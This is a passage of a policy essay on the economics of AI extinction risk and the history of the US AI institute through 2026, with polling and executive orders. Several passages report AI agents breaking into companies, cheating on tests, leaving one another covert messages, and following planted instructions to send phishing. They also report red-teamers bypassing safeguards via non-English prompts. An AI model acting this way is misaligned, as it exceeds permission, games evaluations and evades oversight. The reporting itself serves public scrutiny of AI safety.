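The answer is just as sensitive to *d*, the yearly risk. If *d* is 2%, *g*/*d* is 5, which is below 6, so society should not start at all, whatever its risk aversion. The break-even risk is about 1.7% a year with 10% growth, but would be only 0.5% if growth with AI were 3%. Jones calls his values for *d* "completely made up", and his 10% growth rate is five times what the United States has averaged for 150 years.

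Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would think the risk of extinction much worse, because nobody would be left to recover. Jones acknowledges that they would accept less risk than his model allows.

Governments seldom have to choose between using AI and shutting it down, but they can apply the same formula to a modest precaution, such as a test that delays progress by 30 days. If growth is 10% a year, the delay sacrifices about a twelfth of that, or 0.8% of consumption. With a year of life valued at six years of consumption, the test is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.14 percentage points, or about one chance in 720. If AI adds only half a percent a year to the economy, a reduction of one chance in 14,400 is enough. People who expect little growth from AI should therefore be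 the easiest to persuade that testing is worth the delay.

### If AI also lengthens life

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk of extinction at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year, and mortality may also fall by half, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the largest chance of extinction that society should accept.

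| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Unlimited consumption at once, same mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

With risk aversion of 2 or 3, longer life justifies far more risk than unlimited wealth does. An extra year of life keeps its value when people are already rich, and it directly offsets the years they might lose in a catastrophe.

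Most of the justification for accepting risk comes from the medical gains. If AI halved mortality and left growth at 2%, the same formula with risk aversion of 2 would still justify a risk of about 26%. But if doctors could halve mortality without this AI, its extra growth would justify a risk of only about 4%. A government therefore needs to know whether the medical gains depend on the most dangerous models. If narrower AI and the faster drug approvals that Amodei wants could deliver most of those gains, the case for a large gamble is weak.

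The model gives strange results when society cares almost as much about the distant future as about the present. With risk aversion of 2 and unlimited consumption, the acceptable risk falls to 3% if mortality stays the same, because there is more future to lose. If mortality halves, it rises to 91%, because the benefits of longer life add up over such a long future. Few people would accept a 91% chance of extinction, so this result is probably better evidence against using the model at such extremes than for taking the risk.

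### When nobody knows the risk

Jones's models require a number for the risk, and a government doesn't have one. In a later paper, he cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With risk aversion of 2, even the lower figure is slightly above the limit if AI brings only growth, but both are far below it if AI also halves mortality.

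Not knowing the yearly risk, *d*, makes AI much less valuable. Suppose a government thinks that yearly risks of 1% and 2% are equally likely, and that utility is logarithmic. If it knew the risk, it would use AI for 40 years at 1% and not at all at 2%. If it doesn't know, its best choice in Jones's first model is to use AI for about seven and a half years, which improves the expected future by only 0.6% compared with never using AI. Finding out the risk first would raise the average gain to 5.9%, nearly ten times as much. With risk aversion of 2, the gains are smaller, but finding out still multiplies them by about nine.

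This calculation leaves out the time and money needed to estimate *d*, and no test will determine it exactly. The calculation is still a strong argument for paying people to measure the risk, and it applies equally to a government that hopes to use AI for decades.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output to reduce a risk of death of roughly 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the average American produces in a year. In most of the paper's scenarios, society should spend at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI, even if it gives no weight to future generations.

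In a $30 trillion economy, 1% is $300 billion, or 30,000 times the American institute's $10 million budget. Companies also spend money on safety, and there are not enough trained people to spend $300 billion a year well. The estimate also depends on how well the spending works. Jones's main case assumes that half the risk is avoidable and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable risk. Nobody has good evidence for either number, and he finds that the right amount can be zero if the risk is low and the spending ineffective. But even if his estimate is a thousand times too high, the institute's budget is still too small.

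### Waiting to learn about harms

People can recover from most harms, and may discover that some they feared were never going to happen. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) studies how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology when people are unsure about such harms, which include disinformation, mass unemployment and cyberattacks.

In their example, the technology has a 20% chance of eventually proving disastrous. If it does, the disaster comes after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology by then cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one will ever happen, from 20% at the start to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. The best policy is therefore to let the least dangerous sectors adopt the technology first and the others later. If output from the new technology grows by 2.6%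 a year, compared with 2% from the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years.

If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years. This is because a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Also, when future benefits grow almost as fast as people discount them, people lose little by waiting. In the 2024 version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman limit this claim to cases where the damage would be large.

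Acemoglu and Lensman's result depends on some adoption being irreversible and on people learning about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. It does not depend on fear of risk, because they assume that society cares only about the average outcome. The delays are long partly because they also assume that the new technology starts out no better than the old one. By their formula, no sector should adopt it for the first 18 years in the slower case, or the first nine in the faster one. AI is already better than older methods at many jobs, so 40 to 60 years is a poor guide to how long anyone should wait.

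The order in which sectors adopt AI is more useful to a government that does not know the risk, because the government only has to judge where a failure would do the most harm. It could let accountants use AI agents now and keep those agents away from the controls of power stations until they have a longer record. Companies won't necessarily choose this order themselves, because a sector that could do great harm to the public may bear little of that harm itself.

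*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes that people discover a harm only by using the technology, so they can't learn about it just by waiting. The more widely they use it, the more likely they are to notice the harm. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 a year but has a 35% chance of also doing damage of 3 a year. The expected value of using it for one year is 1 − (0.35 × 3), or −0.05, so a cautious government might refuse.

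But a year of full use shows whether AI is harmful. If it is, the government can end it. There is a 65% chance that it isn't, in which case the second year brings a benefit of 1. The expected total over two years is 0.60, so the government should allow AI to learn whether it is harmful. If nobody can reverse the decision, full adoption has an expected value of −0.10. The best plan in that case is to adopt AI in a little under half the economy, which gives enough chance of noticing any harm to raise the expected total to 0.10.

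Gans's argument works for harms that depend on how people react, because testers can't easily discover in a laboratory what chatbots will do to teenagers' friendships or how teachers will change the homework they set. The argument doesn't work for harms that people could not survive or reverse, but Gans was mostly considering job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks.

A government has much less reason to learn about a harm by exposing the public to it when testers can find it before release. Its choice between Acemoglu's caution and Gans's experiments should depend on the harm. It could allow a new tutoring app in some schools and watch what happens, but require tests before release for whether an AI model helps with biological weapons.

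### The cost of delay to people now alive

About 170,000 people die every day, and advanced AI might one day prevent many such deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) calculates how much risk preventing them could justify, counting only the interests of people already alive. He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to having risky surgery for a fatal disease.

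The average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would end ageing and keep everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. Launching it would then lengthen the average life if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, so any risk below 97% is acceptable. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. The 97% limit therefore depends mostly on the assumption that superintelligence would end ageing.

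The 97% figure is for a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. If researchers can make it safer in the meantime, people should often wait. Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die in each year of waiting, which matches an average of 40 remaining years of life. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting is then worthwhile until the risk falls to just under 20%, which takes about nine years. If the risk starts at 10%, launching at once is better.

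Bostrom thinks safety research would go fastest just after the first sufficiently capable system exists, because researchers could then study that system. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop it quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. Discounting the future or being more averse to risk usually makes a longer wait best, though discounting can favor a shorter one if AI would make life far better.

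Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, which is too high for short delays. At 170,000 deaths a day, the figure is under 0.8% of the world's population, because most people are still far from death. Even if superintelligence would have saved everyone who died during a 30-day test, the delay would deprive about 0.06% of people of their chance at a much longer life. The test would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a disaster that killed everyone by at least 1 in 1,600, so a government can accept Bostrom's moral argument for speed and still want to test.

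In another version of the model, the risk is unknown and a series of tests gives clues about it. The best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. Bostrom notes that the tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results. This is probably his most useful conclusion for a government that doesn't know *d*, though most AI institutes do not meet the condition.

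Bostrom also warns that a pause can backfire. If it comes too early and seems pointless, people may reject a later pause that they need. If it exempts national security, AI work may move to the military, where fewer outsiders can check it. These are reasons to design a pause carefully, but they apply much less to testing one model for a month.

*Full speed ahead*, Häggström's reply to Bostrom, calls support for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In the LessWrong discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom told critics that he would not defend as correct the view that only existing people count, or endorse it all things considered. If future generations count too, a delay of a few years is a small loss compared with the loss of everyone who might ever live, an argument Bostrom himself made in 2003.

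Economists have also added a pause to Jones's model. In *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, Tom Houlden let safety improve while society waited. In August 2025 he corrected an error in his code and found that a pause was sometimes the best choice. A government shouldn't rely heavily on a recommendation that a small change to a model can reverse.

### Whose risk tolerance counts

Jones uses the value of life for an average American, but poorer people should accept more risk because they have more to gain from growth. With risk aversion of 2 and 10% growth, the highest yearly chance of extinction at which someone should be willing to start using AI is 4% for a person who consumes half the American average and 0.8% for a person who consumes twice the average. Bostrom adds that old and sick people also have reason to accept more risk, since they have less time to wait.

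This doesn't mean that a rich country can take the gamble on behalf of the poor. A farmer in Kenya would face the full risk of extinction but might get very little of the growth if most of it went to American shareholders. The executives who decide when to release an AI model are rich enough that more consumption should hardly tempt them, though they may also want fame or power, which the economic model leaves out.

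It also matters whether people choose a risk. Economists estimate the value of a life partly from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs, which they can refuse. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that people accept roughly a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them. Nobody can opt out of a risk of extinction, so $10 million per life may be too low a value to use for it. Asking people is one way to find out what risk they would accept.

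### What people say about safety and speed

Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American technological strength, asked the most direct question in a 2025 survey. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if it meant fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. Among Republicans, 79% chose the rules.

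Later surveys found similar majorities. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports a poll on what regulation should put first. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from a group that campaigns for regulation, reports how voters answered a series of choices between policies. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) and the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cover views on the pace of development. Detailed figures for the last two come from the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) and an Arabic report, El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

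| Survey | Who answered | What they chose between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | US adults, 2025 | Keep safety and data security rules even if AI is slower, or develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| Fox News | 1,002 registered voters, May 2026 | Regulation should put protecting the public interest first, or promoting innovation | 80% to 19% |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 | Mandatory safety and security standards, or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
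| AP-NORC | US adults, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast, about right, or too slow | 64%, 27%, 8% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Americans, September 2026 | Pause powerful AI until people can assess its safety, slow it down, keep the current pace, or go faster | 30%, 47%, 14%, 5% |

These majorities are too large and consistent to be explained by how the questions were worded. They are strong evidence that most Americans don't want their government to drop safety rules to gain speed, but much weaker evidence that they support any particular rule.

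Gallup asked about maintaining rules, which probably sounds more moderate than introducing them. It also combined AI safety with data security, so some respondents may have been thinking about stolen passwords. Gallup did not ask which rules respondents wanted to keep. Fox set innovation against "protecting public interests", which few people would oppose.

In the AI Policy Institute's results, support for a temporary ban on more powerful AI depended heavily on the alternative. Voters preferred a ban to no rules at all by 63% to 17%, but only 21% chose a ban when the alternative was mandatory standards. Campaigners and companies could therefore quote different results to support opposite claims about whether Americans want to stop AI. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight ways of asking about it.

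The institute had asked a similar question in January 2025. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reported that people in that poll preferred a ban to no regulation by 48% to 18%. Support for a ban may have grown by June 2026, but changes in the question or the sample could explain some of the difference.

Wording may also explain why the surveys differ on age. Fox found that 66% of voters under 30 and 88% of those 65 and over put protecting the public first. But in the AP-NORC survey, people under 30 were more concerned than those over 60. Younger people may dislike the speed of change but still want the new products, or they may doubt that regulation will help.

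Americans also want the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, which 79% called important in the Gallup survey. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a September survey of 2,051 adults, reports that people want to slow AI down but also want the United States to develop it faster than China. They might hope that China will slow down too, or they may not have had to choose. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 81% put safety ahead of staying in the lead, although 69% of the same sample thought it important to compete with China.

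None of these questions specified what people would have to give up for a safer model. A person who would wait a month for one might not wait ten years, or might change their mind if the delay affected their mother's cancer treatment. The surveys therefore can't show a government how much yearly risk people would accept for 10% growth. A better question would have people choose among combinations of different delays and reductions in risk.

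### The November 2026 votes

The Democrats' victory in both houses of Congress in the midterm elections is weak evidence about AI safety. AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). Campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and pro-safety groups did well. Those results may interest politicians who hope for money from such groups, but candidates win and lose for many other reasons.

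The local votes on data centres were more one-sided. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, and voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. But opponents were worried about utility bills, water use and air pollution, as Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026). Building a data centre in the next county instead might satisfy someone who voted against it because of their electricity bill, but it wouldn't make the AI safer.

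The AI Policy Institute's June survey gives a better idea of how rules affect opposition to data centres. It found that 57% of voters wanted to ban a local data centre when the alternative was to build it with no AI-specific rules, compared with 38% when the alternative included safeguards. Those safeguards covered workers' protections and transparency as well as extreme risks, so the survey cannot show which of them reduced opposition.

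## How the United States has set the priorities of its AI institute

No law sets out the duties of the US government's AI institute. Presidents, commerce secretaries and White House aides have chosen its priorities through executive orders, press releases and private instructions, which has let them change those priorities quickly. Most Americans want safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, but neither the public nor Congress has decided what the institute should work on.

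### Dropping the word "safety"

The institute began with a fairly broad idea of safety. In March 2024, its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, described its purpose as reducing the risks of AI models and emphasised watermarks that would help people recognise AI-generated content, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models.

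President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended the requirement that developers of the largest models report their training runs and safety tests to the federal government. Three days later he signed a replacement order, calling existing AI policies barriers to American innovation. He also took Biden's AI documents off the White House website, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The institute survived, but its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February, the same month JD Vance spoke in Paris.

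In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had rewritten the agreement that outside researchers sign to work with the institute. NIST removed the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness", asked its partners to prioritise reducing "ideological bias" in models, and dropped the work on labelling AI-generated content that Kelly had emphasised. Researchers can still study the subjects that were removed, but those who want to keep a government partnership can work out which ones to avoid.

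NIST was already cautious about what it published. In October 2024, around 40 researchers spent two days trying to break several AI systems for a NIST programme, and found 139 new ways round their safeguards. Meta's Llama model, for example, would share information about joining terrorist groups if someone asked in Russian or Gujarati. NIST never published the finished study. People familiar with the matter said the agency wanted to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. But a former employee said releasing such studies had been "very difficult" under Biden too.

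On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's announcement, he said people had used "censorship and regulations" for far too long "under the guise of national security". He did not name any regulation imposed by the institute, which had no power to impose one.

Lutnick told the institute to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". He also wanted it to check foreign AI systems for propaganda and back doors (hidden ways in), and to track how America compared with its competitors.

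A small staff has to choose what to focus on, and few people would object to testing whether a model helps with chemical weapons. But what testers can demonstrate depends on what they have the time and permission to look for. In June 2025 the evidence for loss of control came mostly from staged tests, so an official could fairly call the risk speculative. Since July 2026, when AI agents broke into real companies during tests, it has been hard to deny that agents acting without permission are a demonstrable risk. Yet in November 2026 NIST's page about the institute still gave the same three examples. The page introduces them with "such as", so on paper the institute could add a fourth without anyone's permission.

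### The July 2025 Action Plan

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. It recommends more than 90 policies, over 25 of which name NIST, according to slides NIST (2026) presented in March. The plan is mainly meant to help the United States win the AI race, as its title indicates, but it is also meant to help the government understand the dangers of frontier models.

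Under the plan, the institute and its parent agency were to keep up national security tests, help other federal agencies evaluate AI, and write security standards for data centres. They were also to publish tests of whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, and to delete references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's guide to managing AI risk. The plan also gave the institute a part in a research programme on understanding and controlling AI systems, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

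The institute's first prominent result was a study of DeepSeek that autumn, which compared three of the Chinese company's models with four American ones on 19 sets of tests. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. In a simulated environment, the diverted agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. In NIST's press release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Lutnick credited Trump's plan and said the report made it clear that "American AI dominates".

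These tests were useful, for example to a company choosing a model for its customer service. But a cabinet official who presents a safety test as a national victory gives foreign buyers reason to doubt the next test, and gives the testers reason to worry about what would happen if an American model did poorly.

By March 2026, the institute's priorities were mostly about helping the American AI industry. NIST's slides list five: supporting AI adoption across the American economy, shaping conditions abroad so that other countries adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Of these, only supporting secure deployment is close to what Kelly described in 2024.

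The staff's work, as described in the same slides, gives a different impression. Besides the weapons-related tests, the institute had built a replica of Google's office software, filled it with thousands of realistic files, and used it to study how attackers hijack AI agents. It had also developed a system that automatically searches for better attacks, because standard tests often make models look more robust than they are. It had published research on how agents cheat on tests, months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on one.

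This kind of work can move slowly. The Action Plan asked NIST to help prepare the country for AI incidents, but ten months later, in May 2026, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) was still "sketching the problem space". The break-ins followed in July. By early December, NIST had announced the institute's key practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI. The guidance is welcome, but it would have been more useful to OpenAI in May, when its agents began leaving one another messages.

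### A four-day director and three new agreements

In April 2026 the institute hired Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, as its director. The White House removed him four days into the job. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, says some officials thought the same. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the head of NIST had also been the institute's acting director since Fall's resignation.

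Most of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for a company that makes them. Paul Christiano, who leads the institute's safety work, used to run alignment research at OpenAI. There is a reasonable argument for not letting someone judge the models of a company he has just left, so a government that wants expert testers has to manage these conflicts of interest, for example by keeping a director out of decisions about his old employer. Firing a director within a week does not solve the problem, and it warns other candidates that their politics or their former colleagues may count against them.

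In May the institute signed the testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST described them as earlier partnerships that had been renegotiated and were now in line with Lutnick's directions and the Action Plan. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that they cover testing before and after release and allow work in classified settings. According to NIST's slides, a developer under such an agreement also waives its terms of service so that testers can try to jailbreak the model.

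The institute chairs a taskforce on national security testing, which lets specialists from other parts of government take part. Its members in March were the NSA, the health research agency NIH and the departments of Energy, War and Homeland Security. The taskforce is probably the institute's best claim to importance inside the government, because biologists at NIH and hackers at the NSA know things that a handful of AI researchers at NIST do not.

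The White House soon made the institute take down its announcement because officials were still writing an executive order on the same subject. The testers had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, and they continued their work.

### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump was due to sign the AI executive order on 21 May, and the White House had already invited leading AI executives, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). He called off the signing hours beforehand, reportedly because David Sacks had objected. On 2 June he signed a very similar version in private. The biggest change was cutting officials' time to examine a model from 90 days to 30. Some people in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

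The official reason for Trump's AI executive order was that advanced AI raised "new national security considerations", though he also promised not to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) calls the order a fundamental change from the earlier hands-off approach and says the release of Anthropic's Mythos partly inspired the first draft.

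*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, creates a category of "covered frontier models", which have advanced hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, with the help of classified tests. A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on will qualify. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", which the company and the government choose together. These partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the computer systems of hospitals, banks, utilities and other critical infrastructure. Because their early access comes after the 30 days, the public may have to wait a good deal longer.

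Developers can decline all of this. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory system of licensing, preclearance or permits. This clause stops officials from using the order to set up a licensing system, but Congress could still create one, and so could a later president if existing law allowed it. The National Law Review therefore overstates this by calling the clause an explicit prohibition on licensing. Sean Cooksey, a BGR lobbyist who used to be Vance's lawyer, wrote that the industry still feared a voluntary system would later become mandatory. He thought Sacks had won on timing but lost the larger dispute.

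Trump had meanwhile tried to limit the states' power to regulate AI. The law firm Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* connects the June order to a December 2025 order on overriding state AI laws. Together, the two orders would leave frontier developers with few mandatory duties.

The June order also reduced the institute's standing, though it does not mention the institute. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead the work on frontier models. NIST is one of several bodies they must consult, and they consult it only through the Secretary of Commerce. The order covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological virus but was bad at breaking into computers would not be a covered frontier model, so no one would ask for it under this process.

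The NSA employs some of the best hackers in the world, so it is a sensible choice to judge whether a model can hack. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside expert can catch a mistake. Liu proposes having research centres that already work for the Pentagon, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, do the checking. They have secure buildings and take no money from AI developers. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because a company that doesn't make the list cannot find out why. Both changes would leave the final decision with the government, and the burden they add looks small compared with the damage a wrong decision could do.

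### Testing out of public view

About a week after the order, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told the institute to stop publishing its assessments of models. They said the government was still putting the order into effect. Some of their colleagues suspected that Cairncross wanted more control over testing, and were annoyed that a new group would be doing work the institute already did. A White House national security memo from the same period listed the officials responsible for handling AI threats but left the institute out.

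The ban was not complete. On 17 July the institute published NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), about a Chinese model. It later published a joint study with the British institute of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. The Action Plan had asked for assessments of Chinese models, so officials may have made an exception for them. The American public can read about the weaknesses of Chinese models, but it learns about American models mostly from comparisons in which they perform better.

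Some results have to stay secret, but the institute had published for years without helping attackers, and NIST could have asked the NSA to read its drafts. A pause while officials wrote new procedures would have been reasonable, but the procedures were ready in August, and the Associated Press found in November that the institute was still not publishing its safety research.

OpenAI has asked the government, publicly and in private talks, to strengthen the institute, which tests the company's models. OpenAI might be worse off if security officials took over that role. The institute's staff know the technology and have worked with the company since Biden's time, while security officials who know the technology less well might be quicker to call a model risky and delay it. Sacks worries that an overzealous process would slow companies down whoever ran it.

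A White House official said at the start of August that the testing framework Trump had ordered was finished by its deadline and that talks on the next steps had begun. Stanciuc (2026) stresses in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the government can only invite companies to take part. CBS News reported in September that the framework had still not been published. Trump's order had made the tests themselves secret, which is understandable, since developers who had seen a test could train a model to pass it. It is harder to see why the public should not know how a voluntary scheme works, how long it takes, or which companies have joined.

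### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the government used export controls in mid-June to restrict Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to American citizens, and Anthropic then suspended access to Fable. Officials worried that users could get around the models' safeguards. The institute existed to answer this kind of question, and its testers had apparently just examined one of the models.

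Test results play little part in Transformer's account of the decision. The Commerce Department formally imposed the controls, but the outcome came from a struggle among people with access to the president: Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. Officials reportedly briefed Fall on what the model could do. Later, Bessent and Wiles pressed the department to work with Anthropic on reopening access, while another White House official, Ryan Baasch, pushed for terms the industry would like better. The controls ended after a couple of weeks.

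The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, and the institute again had no significant role. No law required approval, but a developer that knows the Commerce Department can cut off a model overnight has a strong reason to wait until officials are satisfied. The government had ruled out licensing at the beginning of June, but within weeks it was deciding case by case which models people could use.

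Nobody has publicly pointed to a finding by the institute that mattered. Without one, it is not a fair defence to say that the institute did its job by briefing the elected leaders and aides who normally make the final decision. If the testers found the safeguards weak in June, nobody has publicly explained what Anthropic had fixed by the time the controls ended. If they found them strong, nobody has publicly explained why the government imposed the controls at all.

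### The White House Accord

After the July break-ins and the September appeals for a slowdown, Trump chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September he and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he called "morally binding". He reasoned that the companies understood they had to police themselves.

The companies promised four layers of control, each of which Mascellino describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Officials met the companies on 3 December and set the first dates, according to a Reuters report in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

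| Layer | What the companies promised | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and stop them from getting into systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
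| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess the controls independently | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Committee of independent directors | Oversee the other layers and receive their reports | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The design is good, and it comes from banking, where the people who take risks, the people who check them and the auditors all work separately. It would have helped OpenAI, whose staff noticed warning signs in May and June but did not connect them. The first layer also includes alignment, so the companies have promised to watch for a risk that is missing from the institute's list of demonstrable risks and that the government does not officially ask its testers to look for.

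The accord's main weakness is that it requires little when one of its layers detects a problem. The auditor reports to the board of the company that hired it. The government has no right under the accord to see the report, and the company does not have to delay a release. The accord also creates no new legal duties, though the companies agreed that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. At the signing, Dario Amodei of Anthropic told reporters that it was only "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility", and Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done.

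The deadlines make the accord more credible, because reporters can check on 1 January whether all six companies have hired an auditor. Stan (2026) was already following the dates in early December in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. It will be much harder to check whether the auditor is any good. A company could satisfy the accord's wording by hiring a friendly firm and giving it two weeks and a few documents.

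The accord also makes the institute's purpose less clear. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if companies are setting up their own teams and hiring outsiders. One sensible role would be checking the auditors, since the institute has no commercial interest in the result, but nobody in the administration has publicly given it that job.

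### The Super Intelligence Force and a third name

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy across the government. Its leader is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former head of the SEC, the financial regulator. He has three deputies, from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and they all report to Trump and Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Its stated purpose is to keep America ahead in AI while protecting its people.

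Clayton believes that speed is a form of safety. "The risk of not being first is high," he said in an interview quoted in The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*. He expects oversight to develop through discussion with companies, as it did when the SEC and the Federal Reserve worked out models of financial risk with the industry. But banks have those discussions with regulators who can fine them or take away their licences, and Clayton has no such power over AI developers. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* points out that nothing officials had released when the force began gave it a part in enforcing the accord.

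*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the force adopted its charter by mid-October. It has 120 days to report to Trump, which would mean mid-February 2027 if the period began with the charter. The report is to cover risks to finance, energy, transport, food and water, and the possible consequences of too much regulation. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that members will also consider whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about hacks, security breaches and attempts to get round safeguards. This may be the most useful question in the charter, because in July the government had to rely on companies to volunteer what had happened, and Anthropic's first explanation turned out to be too favourable to the company.

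On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because he thought the new term better expressed the technology's promise. The legal definition did not change, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, so the new term covers everything the old one did, including spam filters. The order does some harm because researchers already use "superintelligence" for something that does not exist yet and that some of them want to ban. Federal scientists who want to write about that danger now have to find another word for it.

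The institute therefore became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its official tasks stayed almost word for word as Lutnick had written them in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". This suggests that the second renaming changed the vocabulary but, unlike the first, brought no new instructions.

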